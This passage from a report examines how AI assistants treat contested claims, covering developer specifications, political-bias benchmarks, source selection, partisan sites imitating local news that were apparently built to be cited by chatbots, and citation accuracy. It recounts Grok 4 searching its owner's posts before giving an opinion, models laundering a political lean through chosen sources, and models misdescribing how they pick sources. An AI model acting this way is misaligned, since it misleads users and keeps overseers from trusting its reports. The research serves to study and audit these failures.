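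Users and developers could switch the rule off. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it at "user level", and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says that users or developers can explicitly override instructions at that level. A campaign group could therefore build an assistant on OpenAI's model and instruct it to argue the group's case. OpenAI set a default for the sake of predictability, because it thought it impractical for a model to work out afresh in every conversation how to combine political neutrality with helping a user explore ideas, even if a model might in theory do so from general principles.

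In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* said the company did not want to be in the position of adjudicating morality broadly. That August, still before the next major rewrite, the company clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The clarification matters because contested claims are often premises of questions. Someone who asks "Why do immigrants take jobs from citizens?" assumes that they do, so an assistant has to assess that premise before deciding how to answer. It can correct a false premise, but if the premise is unsupported, it can only point out that the evidence is missing.

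OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Objectivity remains the default. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) says the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. That summary doesn't mention reliable sources, on which the 2025 wording depended. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty, one of the five values, now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. An assistant could meet that requirement on a disputed fact by explaining how strong the evidence is, whether or not it names a source.

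Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If the criticism is right, it matters for contested claims because a model that has learned only from easy cases, such as the flat Earth and the morality of slavery, has little guidance when a user asks about immigration and jobs.

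Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies more on reticence. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with opposing politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for its opinion on such an issue, Claude may decline to share it while admitting that it has one. Anthropic applies this reticence mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who will dislike the answer. This standard comes closer to defining "contested" than OpenAI's 2025 rule does, and it covers both facts and values. But Claude still has to decide who is reasonable and informed, and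 when evidence is ambiguous.

xAI, which makes Grok, publishes the standing instructions that Grok receives with each conversation. In the versions from the middle of 2025, Grok was to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and to reach its own conclusion. One version also told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line from the instructions for Grok's account on the social network X in July 2025, after the account had posted antisemitic messages. Of the three companies, xAI leaned most heavily on the model's own judgement. Grok was to collect the competing views as material for a verdict, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would more often have stopped at describing them.

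An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two principles for the models the US government buys, and in December the White House budget office told agencies to write them into their contracts. The first requires a model to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires it to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier's model could satisfy both by weighing evidence and being reticent about politics, without ever naming the source of a claim.

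### How well models make the call

Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They used real edits to compare the models' decisions with those of human editors. In the first task, models had to identify the passages that editors had considered biased. The models were right 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since half the passages were biased. Some models labeled too many passages as biased and others too few, which suggests that they had learned different standards of neutrality.

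In the second task, the models rewrote biased passages. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors had not. Paid raters from the general public still judged the models' versions more neutral than the editors' 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time.

These models are several generations old, and later ones would probably score higher. Neutral wording is also only part of the problem, since one loaded adjective can bias a passage even if nobody disputes its facts. The split between the raters and the editors will probably persist even as scores improve. If developers train a model on ordinary users' preferences, it may learn a version of neutrality that the public likes but Wikipedia's experienced editors would reject.

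More recent tests mostly measure whether a model treats opposing political views alike. In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same task from opposing political positions. Another model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Scores for acknowledging opposing perspectives were much lower, with Opus 4.1 at 46% and Grok 4 at 34%. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time, so people don't fully share a standard even for this fairly simple comparison.

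OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to emotionally charged. The graders looked for several faults, including the model giving political opinions as its own and covering only one side. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but were less objective on charged ones, especially strongly liberal ones. Charged wording could also affect whether an assistant treats a claim as contested, even though it has no bearing on whether experts disagree.

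*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed their developers' written rules, using other models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. OpenAI's models tended to do better than Anthropic's at presenting varied political opinions, although GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. So a model that presents many viewpoints well may still be less reliable at not pushing one.

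A model could do well on all three tests and still be bad at recognising contested claims. If it hedged equally on left-wing and right-wing conspiracy theories, it would be perfectly even-handed. A model also scores higher on Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives when it mentions the other side, whether or not that side has any evidence. A more direct test would use questions where the balance of expert opinion is known, such as those Koehler took from the Chicago panel of economists. Researchers could then check whether a model asserts the claims that nearly all of the panel accepts and reports a dispute where the panel is split.

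Written rules can also be too vague to test precisely. In 2025 OpenAI asked members of the public to rank possible answers and compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Spec. The rankings largely matched. But OpenAI warned that a sentence such as "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can be read in many ways, which could produce different rankings. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, so its agreement with the public may partly reflect that training rather than the text of the Spec.

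### Who gets to define "contested"

The most basic objection to all these rules is that calling a claim contested is already a political act. A developer who lists a question as open may give dissenters standing they don't deserve, while listing it as settled shuts them out. The executive order on federal AI, for example, requires neutrality but names unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with ideological dogma. Many social scientists study both as empirical subjects and argue about how to measure them. To follow the order, a supplier has to accept somebody's view of the line between science and dogma.

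Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept much of this objection. They argue that no system can be fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and because bias enters through the data, the algorithms and the users. They still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, since it comes in degrees. That seems right. Some ways of separating open questions from settled ones are less arbitrary than others, even if none is perfectly neutral. Philosophers of education have long argued about which questions teachers should present as open, and they have proposed some useful ways to draw the line.

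One option is to call a claim contested when experts disagree about it, which is the standard in this report's definition. This relies on people who know the evidence, and some questions have expert surveys that an assistant can consult. But the result can depend entirely on who counts as an expert. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports a survey in which about 73% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, while about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists know the arguments best, but they may have chosen the field because they already believed in God. An assistant that reported "what the experts think" would give opposite answers depending on which group it consulted. Sanger's complaint about Wikipedia's treatment of religious scholars is also a dispute about who counts as an expert.

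The alternative is to count a claim as contested when large numbers of the public disagree about it. This is a bad test for facts, although anyone can check it with a poll, no one has to rank the experts, and it keeps an assistant from seeming to despise half its users. The Pew Research Center (2015), in *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society*, found that 88% of the scientists it surveyed, but only 37% of US adults, considered genetically modified foods generally safe to eat. Under this test, a well-funded campaign could make a settled fact contested by persuading enough people to doubt it, and the same claim could be settled in one country and contested in another.

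Public disagreement is a better test of whether a claim is contested when the question is one of value, where expertise counts for less. OpenAI used a version of this test in 2025 when it told its models to answer moral questions directly if cultures and legal systems broadly agree. Some philosophers reject the test even for questions of value. In *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981), R. F. Dearden proposed that a matter is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. Michael Hand defended this standard in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008) and applied it to morality. He concluded that schools should not teach the moral status of homosexuality as an open question, because the arguments that homosexuality is wrong fail, however many people accept them.

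Hand's approach is reasonable for a teacher whose lessons parents and officials can see and challenge. It is riskier for an assistant that answers millions of people, because one company's judgment of a moral argument would decide what all of them are told is settled. Counting opinions has the opposite weakness. An assistant that followed public opinion in the 1950s would have treated many prejudices as respectable positions, and some as beyond dispute.

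A third reply is to disclose the definition so that people can challenge it. The federal order partly takes this approach by letting suppliers meet the neutrality principle through disclosure of documents such as a model's standing instructions and specifications. But a general document reveals little about a particular answer. A user who knows that Claude is reticent where "reasonable, informed people disagree" still can't tell why it treated one question as open and another as closed.

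Disclosure would be more useful in the answer itself. An assistant that describes economists as divided on the minimum wage could add the Chicago panel's percentages, so that the user can see what "divided" means and object if the panel seems too small, too old or too American. The assistant can do the same for claims it treats as settled, for example by mentioning the study of 657,461 Danish children when a parent asks about the MMR vaccine.

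The replies are compatible if the assistant first separates the parts of a question. On the death penalty, it could use expert opinion to decide that the evidence on deterrence is inconclusive, and name the National Research Council so that the user can check. On whether the state may execute anyone, it could describe the main moral positions and who holds them, without implying that criminologists could settle the matter. The decision is still partly political, because someone has to choose the council over another body, but this approach limits the dispute to choices that the user can see.

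## How the choice of sources can carry the model's own view

An assistant that treats a claim as contested has to choose which sources to name. Economists have published far more studies of immigration and jobs than fit in one answer, so the assistant has to leave most of them out, and its selection can mislead a user even if every attribution is accurate. Wikipedia's NPOV dispute essay, a guide to complaints that an article breaks the neutral point of view policy, similarly warns that an article can present every fact fairly and still be biased because of which facts its editors included or left out.

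An assistant's choice of sources is misleading when it presents the assistant's own lean as the sources' view. Tuchman's reporters could do this on purpose by choosing whom to quote. A model can do it unintentionally, because its lean is a tendency, left by training, to favour one kind of answer. That tendency can affect which studies it names as easily as what it asserts.

### How three true attributions can mislead

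Suppose ten independent studies have tested whether immigration causes job losses among citizens. Five found losses and five did not. Each study has a 0.7 chance of reporting losses if they are real, and a 0.3 chance of reporting them by mistake if they are not. A reader with no opinion starts with a probability of 0.5 that the losses are real, or odds of 1 to 1.

Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies these odds by how much likelier each result is if losses are real than if they are not. A study that found losses multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A study that found none multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. A reader who sees the full tally therefore gets

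(7/3)⁵ × (3/7)⁵ = 1.

The two sets of studies cancel out, and the reader stays at 0.50.

Now suppose the assistant names only three studies, all of which found losses. A trusting reader, who assumes that the assistant picked them without regard to their results, gets

(7/3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7.

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of 12.7/13.7, or about 0.93. This reader is now nearly certain of a claim on which the research is evenly split, even though the assistant reported all three studies correctly.

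A third reader knows that the assistant names three loss studies whenever at least three of the ten exist. From the same answer, this reader learns only that there are at least three, which was fairly likely either way. If losses are real, the chance that fewer than three studies report them is

0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ + 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.002,

where the terms cover none, one and two loss studies, and 10 and 45 are the numbers of ways to pick one or two studies from ten. So the assistant would give this answer with probability 0.998. If losses are not real, the chance of fewer than three is

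0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ + 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.383,

and the assistant would give the answer with probability 0.617. The odds are 0.998/0.617, or about 1.62 to 1, and the reader should reach only 1.62/2.62, or about 0.62.

Three hand-picked studies are weaker evidence when the literature is larger. If there were thirty studies instead of ten, at least three would almost certainly report losses whether or not the losses were real, so a reader who knows the studies were hand-picked should keep the probability of real losses at 0.50. An assistant with web access can usually find three studies for either side of a well-researched dispute.

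Naming one study from each side doesn't solve the problem. This leaves a reader at a probability of 0.50, which is right when the studies split five to five. If they split nine to one in favour of losses, the full tally would justify odds of (7/3)⁸, or a probability of about 0.999, but the balanced answer would still leave the reader at 0.50. Citing the three loss studies, which was misleading before, would now leave a trusting reader at 0.93, much closer to 0.999. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the selection is fair.

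Real studies often share data and differ in quality, and few readers do this arithmetic. Those complications change the numbers, but the trusting reader would still make the same mistake.

### What the search system returns

The selection of sources can be skewed before the model reads anything. Most assistants that search the web rely on a search engine and can only cite what it returns. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier audits of ordinary search engines, which found that news results concentrate on a small number of popular outlets, whoever is searching. Several of those audits also found that Google tends to show more left-leaning sources. The wording of users' queries adds its own political slant. Even an assistant that summarised the top results accurately would reproduce these skews.

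The tilt doesn't always go the same way. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic service that used web search to answer questions. Of the references that matched an outlet in a national media survey, 57% went to outlets whose audiences lean right. The tilt appeared for every type of question and was strongest for policy questions. The survey measured audiences, so an outlet counted as right-leaning could still have published a neutral report. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster, although it is the country's most widely used news source. A user who asked about Icelandic politics would have had no way of noticing its absence.

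Counting citations can't show whether the search engine failed to return RÚV or the model left it out. A larger comparison, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limit. The researchers judged that 27.1% of the citations from ten models came from types of source unsuited to the subject, and traced most of the variation in citation quality to differences between the companies that provide the models. They suspect that the companies' search systems cause these differences. That is plausible, but models from the same company also share much of their training, which could be a cause too.

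Sometimes a search engine returns poor sources because nobody has published better ones. Researchers call such a gap a data void. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) examined why chatbots occasionally cite websites linked to the Kremlin. Their small study found little evidence for some earlier researchers' conclusion that Russia was deliberately flooding the web to influence the models. It concluded that data voids could explain such citations.

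The voids differ between languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots were far more likely to repeat the claims when asked in Mandarin than in English, which NewsGuard attributes to the much greater amount of state-sponsored content on Mandarin-language websites. A bilingual user could get two different accounts of Taiwan from the same model, each with sources.

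### Which documents the model picks

The model also chooses among the documents that the search returns. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) were among the first to study this choice, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. They paired each paragraph with at least five from the opposing side, in both orders, and calculated how often the model's answer agreed with it.

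The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made no difference or slightly reduced a paragraph's chance of winning. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised it substantially. The models responded to relevance and largely ignored signs of quality that matter to people, so a publisher could influence their answers without improving the evidence. The models tested were from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and current ones may well weigh evidence better.

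Wan and colleagues left out each page's address and date, so their models could not consider an outlet's reputation. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested what happens when a model does know the source. They gave twelve models pairs of news articles with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which article met higher journalistic standards. A model judging only the content would have chosen each outlet about half the time. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets, and the models with strong preferences largely favoured the same ones.

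The researchers then used real news articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. For each event, the model acted as a news editor and picked one of three articles. It saw no outlet names in one version and the real names in another. In other versions, the researchers swapped the names, so a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

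Most models picked left-leaning and centrist outlets more often than right-leaning ones. When outlet names were moved to different articles, the models' choices tended to follow the names, so an article with a right-leaning perspective was picked more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The articles' content also affected the choices, but the names had a large effect of their own. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the preference for left-leaning and centrist material, and in some cases strengthened it.

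This is the most direct evidence that a model's choice of sources can have a political lean, but it doesn't show that the lean is unjustified. Outlets differ in accuracy, and a reader who can't check an article has good reason to consider who published it. Some of the preferences Khan and colleagues found were plainly reasonable. For example, the models picked papers attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. Wikipedia's source list also rates some outlets above others. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the models' preferences are good or bad.

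Unlike Wikipedia's ratings, the models' preferences have no published reasons, and the researchers could not establish where they came from. They found that the rankings did not simply follow how often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of training text. Fox News often appeared near the phrase but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked higher.

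The preferences also depend on superficial features of a source's name. One small OpenAI model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% of the time when given its handle on X. Khan and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by imitating a trusted brand. None of the twelve models was among the strongest of its time, and writing an answer is more complicated than picking one article out of three. But the larger models in the study had stronger preferences, so there is little reason to expect that greater capability alone would remove them.

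### What developers can do to the selection

Developers influence both the search and the model's preferences. In the study by Khan and colleagues, two models with the same base but different further training had markedly different preferences among sources. A developer could use such training to promote reliable outlets, friendly ones or business partners, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which.

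A model may look to its owner's views when choosing sources, even if the developer hasn't told it to. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Its displayed reasoning showed that it searched X for posts on the conflict by Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering "Israel". Other users got similar results. Willison could find nothing in Grok's standing instructions that told it to consult Musk, and he suspected that the model had connected a request for its opinion with the owner of the company that built it. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the instructions.

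Grok's users found out about Musk's influence on its answer only because the interface displayed its searches. If Grok had instead given two accurate quotations from foreign-policy analysts, chosen because they agreed with Musk, the answer would have looked better researched than the single word "Israel", and users would have found the influence much harder to detect.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

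Publishers can influence which sources a model chooses, without access to the model, by putting suitable pages where it will find them. In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico Magazine of how seven chatbots handled US election questions. The prompts involved twelve partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

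ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%). Each chatbot gave about 24 answers, so the exact order means little. NewsGuard built its prompts around these sites, so the overall figure doesn't measure how often chatbots cite them when answering ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

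The audit is still worrying for anyone who hopes that attribution will help users judge claims. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, even if links to others followed. Those answers did attribute their claims in the narrow sense, but users could learn very little from the name. The Alaska Independent belongs to a group called American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, which is aligned with the Republicans. Users can't tell this from either site's name, and they could easily confuse The Alaska Independent with the Juneau Independent, a genuine local outlet. The Reuters handbook would have required the answers to state the owner's interest as well as the name.

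Visiting the site may not help users much in judging it. In research published by the Columbia Journalism Review, people tried partisan sites of this kind, and more than a third formed a good first impression, often because of a clean design or the lack of a paywall. Most participants had a negative view by the end of the study, but the most commonly mentioned drawbacks emerged only on repeat visits, and someone who follows one link from a chatbot's answer gets only a first impression.

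A month after the audit, Huo (2026) reported a similar case for NPR, the US public radio network, in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions about the elections. ChatGPT cited a network of imitation news sites in 19 of its answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories that site had published were about McCann.

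Whoever made the network seems to have had chatbots in mind. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Many articles take the form of questions and answers, which is the kind of relevance that swayed the models Wan and colleagues tested. Unlike most websites, each site also has a plain-text file that lists its articles for language models. The operator set up all the sites on 15 September, and by 22 October ChatGPT was citing them. NPR could not identify the operator. The Democratic party's congressional campaign committee and one of the candidates the sites promoted both denied involvement.

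Gemini did not cite the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. Google search didn't show the sites on its first page of results either. Google said it had earlier detected a policy violation and acted on it, and that its AI features depend on search rankings designed to block spam. NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots' answers vary, but the contrast suggests that filtering at the search stage can keep such sites out of an answer.

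OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgements. This is the main argument for attribution, but it assumes that users can judge the sources they are given. In this case, they would have had to find out who was behind the Kalamazoo Beacon, which NPR's reporters couldn't do. After receiving OpenAI's reply, NPR repeated a query five times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

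### Where chatbots resisted propaganda

Chatbots did much better in an earlier test against foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment NPR ran with NewsGuard that July. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, and the researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one of the questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The researchers put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with internet access.

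The chatbots rebutted the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a rebuttal, an answer had to open with an accurate reply or challenge the false premise, analyse the claim or its sources correctly, and reach the right conclusion. All six chatbots met this standard on the monastery question. The chatbots also failed to challenge false stories less often than ordinary search results did. A search counted as a failure if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time.

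In some answers, the chatbots used attribution the way its supporters hope. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media" and not from audited data. An answer like this gives users a reason to discount a source, which the source's name alone wouldn't give them.

Chatbots have probably improved at this. In NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, ten leading models repeated stories from a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time, according to Lawfare. The models failed to recognise that sites with names such as the "Boston Times" were Russian propaganda. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so we can't compare their figures to work out how much chatbots have improved.

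In the 2026 test, researchers asked Meta AI about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, and it attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report, and the story came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Naming a respectable source made the fabrication more credible. Claude's answers contained state-aligned sources more often when it failed to rebut a story than when it succeeded. This suggests that bad sources can make an answer less accurate, though harder questions might also bring up worse sources.

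Chatbots could resist the Russian government in July but were misled by the Kalamazoo Beacon in October because the tasks were different. Each of the 15 foreign stories made a specific false claim, and NewsGuard had already published fact-checks of them or supplied them to NPR. The Beacon could promote McCann with accurate articles about his record. An assistant that checked every sentence would find nothing to rebut, because the site misled readers through its choice of subjects and its disguise. There was also far less independent coverage of a congressional candidate's affordability plan than of the war in Ukraine. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

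The July test therefore shows that models can evaluate sources when something prompts them to. It is weaker evidence about laundering, because laundering doesn't require false claims.

### Telling laundering from a lopsided literature

An assistant that names three studies on one side may be using them to disguise its own bias, or it may be reporting a literature in which nearly everyone agrees. A reader can't tell which from a single answer, as the ten-study example shows. If nine of the ten studies found losses, an assistant that picked three at random would name three loss studies 70% of the time. If the studies were split evenly, it would still do so about 8% of the time.

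A lean is easier to detect across several answers than in one. Suppose an assistant names three studies on each of three questions, and each question has ten studies to choose from, five with conclusions the left likes and five with conclusions the right likes. An assistant choosing at random would name only left-friendly studies on all three questions once in 1,728 times. An auditor who saw that pattern would have good reason to suspect a lean. But this test works only for questions where the auditor already knows how the evidence divides, from a thorough review or a survey of experts such as the Chicago panel.

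NewsGuard's audit lacked such a baseline. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap could reflect political bias, which would fit the preferences that Khan and colleagues found. It could also reflect supply, because NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so a chatbot with no political preference might have produced a similar gap. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would need to know how many relevant articles each side had available.

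A combined score is even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. A developer couldn't tell from that figure whether to fix the search system, fix the model or correct factual errors.

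It would be more useful to compare the relevant published work, the documents the search returned, and the sources the answer named. The skew comes from the search system if the published work divides evenly but the search returns mostly one side, and from the model if the search returns an even mixture but the model names only one side. Developers can make this comparison because they have the search records, but outside researchers usually see only the final answer and sometimes the list of pages the assistant consulted.

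Researchers can also isolate the model's influence by swapping details between sources. Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names and left the articles unchanged. For a dispute among economists, a researcher could instead swap the studies' conclusions, so that a large, careful study appears to find gains and a weak one appears to find losses. If the assistant stops citing the careful study after the swap, it is choosing sources by their conclusions rather than their quality.

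For all these tests, someone has to decide what a fair selection would have been, and counting papers isn't enough. Sources that merely repeat one another shouldn't count separately, for the reason Goldman gave, and a review by the National Academies deserves more weight than one small study. People who disagree about immigration will also disagree about some of those weights. A test can still detect whether an assistant judges the studies it favours less strictly than the rest, which is the fault that matters most here.

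### Whether disclosing the selection rule would help

One remedy is for the assistant to disclose how it chooses sources. In the example, knowing the rule lowers a reader's estimate from 0.93 to 0.62, which removes most of the error. The estimate doesn't return to 0.50 because the reader learns nothing from the rule about the seven studies the assistant left out. The reader also needs to know roughly how many studies exist and be willing to discount evidence that looks good.

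The assistant may also be unable to describe correctly how it chooses sources. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing paragraphs were, and the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs decided the models' answers. Khan and colleagues found that the outlets a model ranked highly when asked directly were often not the ones it favoured when choosing articles. A model might, with apparent sincerity, describe itself as preferring large, recent studies while choosing sources by journal name.

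It would be better for the developer to set a rule that outsiders can check. For example, the assistant might first name the latest major review, then the largest study on each side, and disclose any conflicts of interest. Khan and colleagues found some evidence that models follow specific criteria more readily than general appeals to fairness. In a shopping task, one model picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. In the news task, telling models not to be biased had little effect. Few users would read such a rule, but critics could compare thousands of answers with it and publish the exceptions.

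For the individual user, the tally is more useful than the rule. An assistant could write, "Of the ten studies I found, five reported job losses and five did not," and then describe one from each side. In the example, this gives the reader enough information to stay at 0.50, and it works equally well when the studies split nine to one. The count can still mislead if the search missed half the field, so the assistant should also say where it looked. If Koehler's results apply here, the examples the assistant chooses to illustrate the tally will still affect readers' impressions.

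## Whether the cited source supports the claim

An assistant can choose its sources fairly and still misreport them. To measure how often this happens, researchers split an answer into claims and read the source cited for each one. They count a claim as supported if it appears in the source.

Sources rarely use the same words as the answer, so the people checking need a standard for deciding whether a source supports a claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed one called "attributable to identified sources". A rater puts "According to" and the source in front of the sentence, and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The paragraph doesn't mention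 his age, but a reader would accept that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

Testing whether a cited source supports a claim does not measure whether the claim is true or the source is reliable, which Rashkin and colleagues left to other measures. For example, a flat-Earth website fully supports the sentence "The Earth is flat". A source can also pass the test if the model added it after writing the sentence.

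Whether the source supports the claim matters more when an assistant attributes the claim than when it only adds a link. A true sentence is still true if its link goes to the wrong page, but a sentence saying that the National Academies reported something is false if they never reported it. An assistant that always attributed contested claims would therefore make a false statement about a source whenever that source didn't support the claim.

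### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used the "according to" test to calculate two scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence in whole or in part. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts if the sentence's other citations cover the rest and none of them supports the whole sentence alone.

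Suppose an assistant answers the immigration question in four sentences:

| Sentence | Citation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies find that immigration has little effect on natives' employment. | National Academies | Full |
| Recent immigrants seem to lower the employment of earlier ones, but immigrants also start firms that create jobs. | National Academies; Azoulay and colleagues | Each supports half, and together they support all of it |
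| Immigration has lowered the employment of Black Americans. | Borjas and colleagues | Partial, because the finding is about men |
| These effects will grow over the next decade. | None | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the answer's four citations count, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. The citation of Borjas and colleagues doesn't count because it supports only part of its sentence and no other citation supports the rest.

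An assistant can improve its precision or recall without improving the answer. If it deleted the citation of Borjas and colleagues, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, but the reader would lose the only clue to where the claim came from. If it cited every source after every sentence, it would be less likely to miss a source that supports the claim, but precision would fall because most of the citations would be irrelevant.

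The invented answer is about as well sourced as the real ones that Liu and colleagues examined in early 2023. They hired 34 people to check four AI search engines' answers to 1,450 varied queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

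Those systems are long out of date, but the audit also exposed a lasting weakness of the scores. The engines with higher precision were rated less useful. Four engines are too few to establish a pattern, but the researchers plausibly suggested that engines can get high precision by copying their sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was about the wrong subject.

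### Crediting the right publisher

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave each of eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

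The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Grok 3 linked to error pages in response to 154 of its 200 prompts. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones, but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often.

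Few people use an assistant this way, and the researchers ran each query only once. But an assistant needs the same skill of matching a passage to its publisher when it attributes a claim. Some tools linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the originals. An answer that began "According to Yahoo News" would then credit a company that had only republished the story, and a reader would judge the claim by the wrong outlet's reputation.

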